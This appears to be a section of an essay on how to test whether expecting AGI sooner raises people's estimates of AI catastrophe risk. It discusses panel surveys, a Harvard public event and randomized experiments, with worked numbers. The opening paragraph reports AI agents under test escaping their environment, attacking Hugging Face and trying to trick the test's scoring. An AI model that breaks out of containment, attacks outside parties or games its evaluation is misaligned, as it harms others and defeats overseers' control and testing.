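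If the organisers repeat both questions in late 2026, they will have to account for the events of that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, says that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored and trick the scoring. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

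An expert who read about this could reasonably conclude that AI was more capable than she had thought, and so expect AGI earlier. She could also conclude that companies had less control over their systems, which would raise her risk estimate regardless of when she expected AGI. In September, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president Greg Brockman hinted that the era of AGI might be starting. That month an Anthropic researcher also resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team responded by putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Some panelists may simply have moved towards numbers they heard from people they respect.

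Comparing panelists who lived through the same summer can reduce the problem. Suppose those who moved their AGI date five years earlier also raised their risk estimates by 3 points. That looks like 0.6 points for each year the date moved. But if panelists whose dates stayed the same raised their estimates by 2.5 points, the change in dates can explain only the remaining 0.5 points, or 0.1 points per year. Even this could be too high, because the panelists who moved their dates may have followed the attack most closely.

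Calmer periods would be easier to interpret. News about speed, such as a faster chip or a new result on a test of long software tasks, would also be easier to interpret if it contained no information about whether the systems were under control.

### One evening at Harvard

Researchers can give people new information themselves, rather than wait for the news, and question them before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes how Greg Kestin and Nate Soares did this at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on his book's argument that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising some counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

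Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Only 35 people changed their answers, and 29 of them raised their estimates. The 15 who had heard a little about the subject beforehand raised theirs by 12 points on average, while none of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them.

There was no control group, and nobody asked the audience when they expected AGI, so we can't tell whether people became more worried because they now expected it sooner, because Soares persuaded them that AI would be hard to control, or because they felt some pressure to agree with him. Anonymous answers should have reduced that pressure. The answer choices were also wide ranges, so anyone who changed their answer appeared to move by at least several points.

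The size of the change can still be compared with Lifland's forecasts, in which risk falls by about a third of a percentage point per year between the 2030s and 2040–2060. At that rate, he would have to move his date almost 20 years earlier to raise his estimate by as much as the average person at Harvard raised theirs in an hour.

### Randomly assigned timelines

An experiment with random assignment would come much closer to testing the account. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang have run one on timelines, though not on catastrophe. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their study of 2,440 American adults, and ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates it to March 2024. Menon and Zhang showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060.

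UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read the shorter timelines became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but didn't meaningfully change their views about when those losses would happen. An earlier expected date for job losses therefore can't easily explain the extra worry. They may have become anxious just from reading about automation as something close at hand. Or they may have accepted that transformative AI was coming sooner but expected employers to be slow to use it.

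Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes another experiment, in which researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophe raised people's concern about it, but the researchers varied which danger people read about, not when it would happen. Field's experiment with four readings, mentioned earlier, was small and didn't record timelines. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns evidence about AGI dates and measures both timelines and risk estimates before and after.

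The design itself is simple. Researchers would recruit people who can give sensible answers to both questions, perhaps from the AI Impacts survey pool, and ask for an AGI date and a risk estimate with no deadline. They would then give a random half some evidence that AGI will come early. The other half would read something of the same length about AI that has no bearing on dates. Everyone would answer both questions again, ideally once straight away and once a month later, since people may go along with an argument for an afternoon and then forget it. The results might look like this:

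| Group average | Date before | Date after | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read evidence for early AGI | 2045 | 2040 | 12% | 13.5% |
| Read something else | 2045 | 2044 | 12% | 12.5% |

The first group's dates moved five years and the second group's moved one, so the evidence itself moved dates 4 years earlier. By the same subtraction, it raised risk estimates by 1 point. The effect of the timeline is then

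1 point / 4 years = 0.25 points a year

If two people's timelines differed by a decade, their risk estimates would differ by only 2.5 points as a result. Among attendees at the Summit, risk estimates differed by about 1.5 points for each year of difference in timelines. If the same effect applied there, timelines would account for about a sixth of that difference.

An effect this small takes a large sample to detect. If individual changes in risk estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. That is about twice as many people as AI Impacts had in its entire latest round. Even with that many people and a measured difference of exactly 1 point, the confidence interval around the 0.25 would run from about 0.08 to 0.43. If the evidence were persuasive enough to move dates by 8 years, the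 expected difference would be 2 points, which takes only a quarter as many people to detect.

### Other routes from the evidence to the risk estimate

Random assignment shows that the evidence changed people's risk estimates. Dividing the 1-point rise by 4 years assumes that the evidence did so *only* by changing their timelines, which is much harder to guarantee. A chart of rapid progress might also persuade people that AI will quickly surpass human ability once it matches it, or that companies are being reckless. If half of the rise came from such beliefs, the effect of the timeline itself would be 0.125 points a year rather than 0.25.

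The error can also make the effect look too small. The evidence might describe systems that follow instructions better every year, which could reassure people. If that lowered their risk estimates by 1 point, the shorter timeline must have raised them by 2 points to produce a net rise of 1, and the true effect would be 0.5 points a year.

Researchers could also measure whether beliefs about takeoff speed and trust in companies changed. But adjusting for those beliefs is risky because they may have changed *because* the timeline did, as the previous section explains. A better approach is to move dates in several unrelated ways. One group could read about growing investment in computer chips, another about the falling median dates in expert surveys, and a third about power shortages that might delay AGI. Each kind of evidence would have its own side effects on other beliefs. If the estimated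 effect were about 0.25 points a year in every group, including the one whose dates moved later, those side effects would be an unlikely explanation. If the estimates ranged from −0.5 to 2, researchers would learn that the content of the evidence matters more than the date.

### "Very close to synonymous"

In an online discussion, someone worried that investors who became convinced of short timelines would rush to put money into AI without caring about the danger. A researcher who had feared something similar about their own paper replied that this hadn't really happened. In their experience, getting people to take short timelines seriously was "very close to synonymous with getting them to care about AI risk".

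This claim deserves some weight because it is about changes within people, and the researcher had watched some of those changes happen. But the researcher also admitted that there was probably some selection bias in who contacted them, and gave the investor Masayoshi Son as an example of someone who wouldn't. This bias could be large. Suppose 1,000 readers shorten their timelines and only 200 of them become worried. If 10% of the worried readers and 1% of the others get in touch, the researcher hears from 20 worried people and 8 calm ones. Most of the people who get in touch would support the claim, even though 80% of the readers stayed calm.

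The researcher also tried to explain why some people expect AI soon but aren't afraid. They thought most of these people expect AI companies to multiply their revenue a hundredfold within five years, rather than to become capable of setting up a worldwide totalitarian state. This is a fair warning about definitions, since some supposed short-timeline optimists probably do mean only that AI will be good business. But the explanation comes close to making the claim true by definition. If people count as taking short timelines seriously only when they believe AI companies could soon rule the world, then everyone who counts already holds a frightening belief, and it would be odd if they weren't worried.

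Kurzweil doesn't fit the explanation either, because his definition of AGI is very demanding. People can also start to care about a risk without giving it a higher probability. Someone who has put the risk at 5% for years might start to care about it only when she realises that it could affect her own children.

### Results that would count against the account

The table lists each design and the version of the claim it tests. A result in the last column would be a better reason to doubt the account than another famous exception.

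| Design | Version of the claim it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts with a fixed deadline | A person's risk estimate is higher when AGI is likelier to arrive before the deadline | People give the same risk by 2100 even when told to suppose that AGI arrives well before then |
| Conditional forecasts for equal periods after arrival | A person thinks AGI is more dangerous if it arrives earlier | Most people give the same or a lower risk for 2030 as for 2060 |
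| Repeated surveys of different people | A group's risk estimates rise as its dates move earlier | Average risk stays flat over several rounds while dates move a long way, with similar respondents each time |
| A panel of the same people | People who shorten their timelines raise their risk estimates more than others do | Over the same months, people whose dates moved earlier change their risk estimates no more than people whose dates stayed put |
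| A randomised experiment | Coming to expect AGI earlier raises risk estimates on average | Several kinds of evidence move dates by years, while risk estimates stay within a fraction of a point of the comparison group's |
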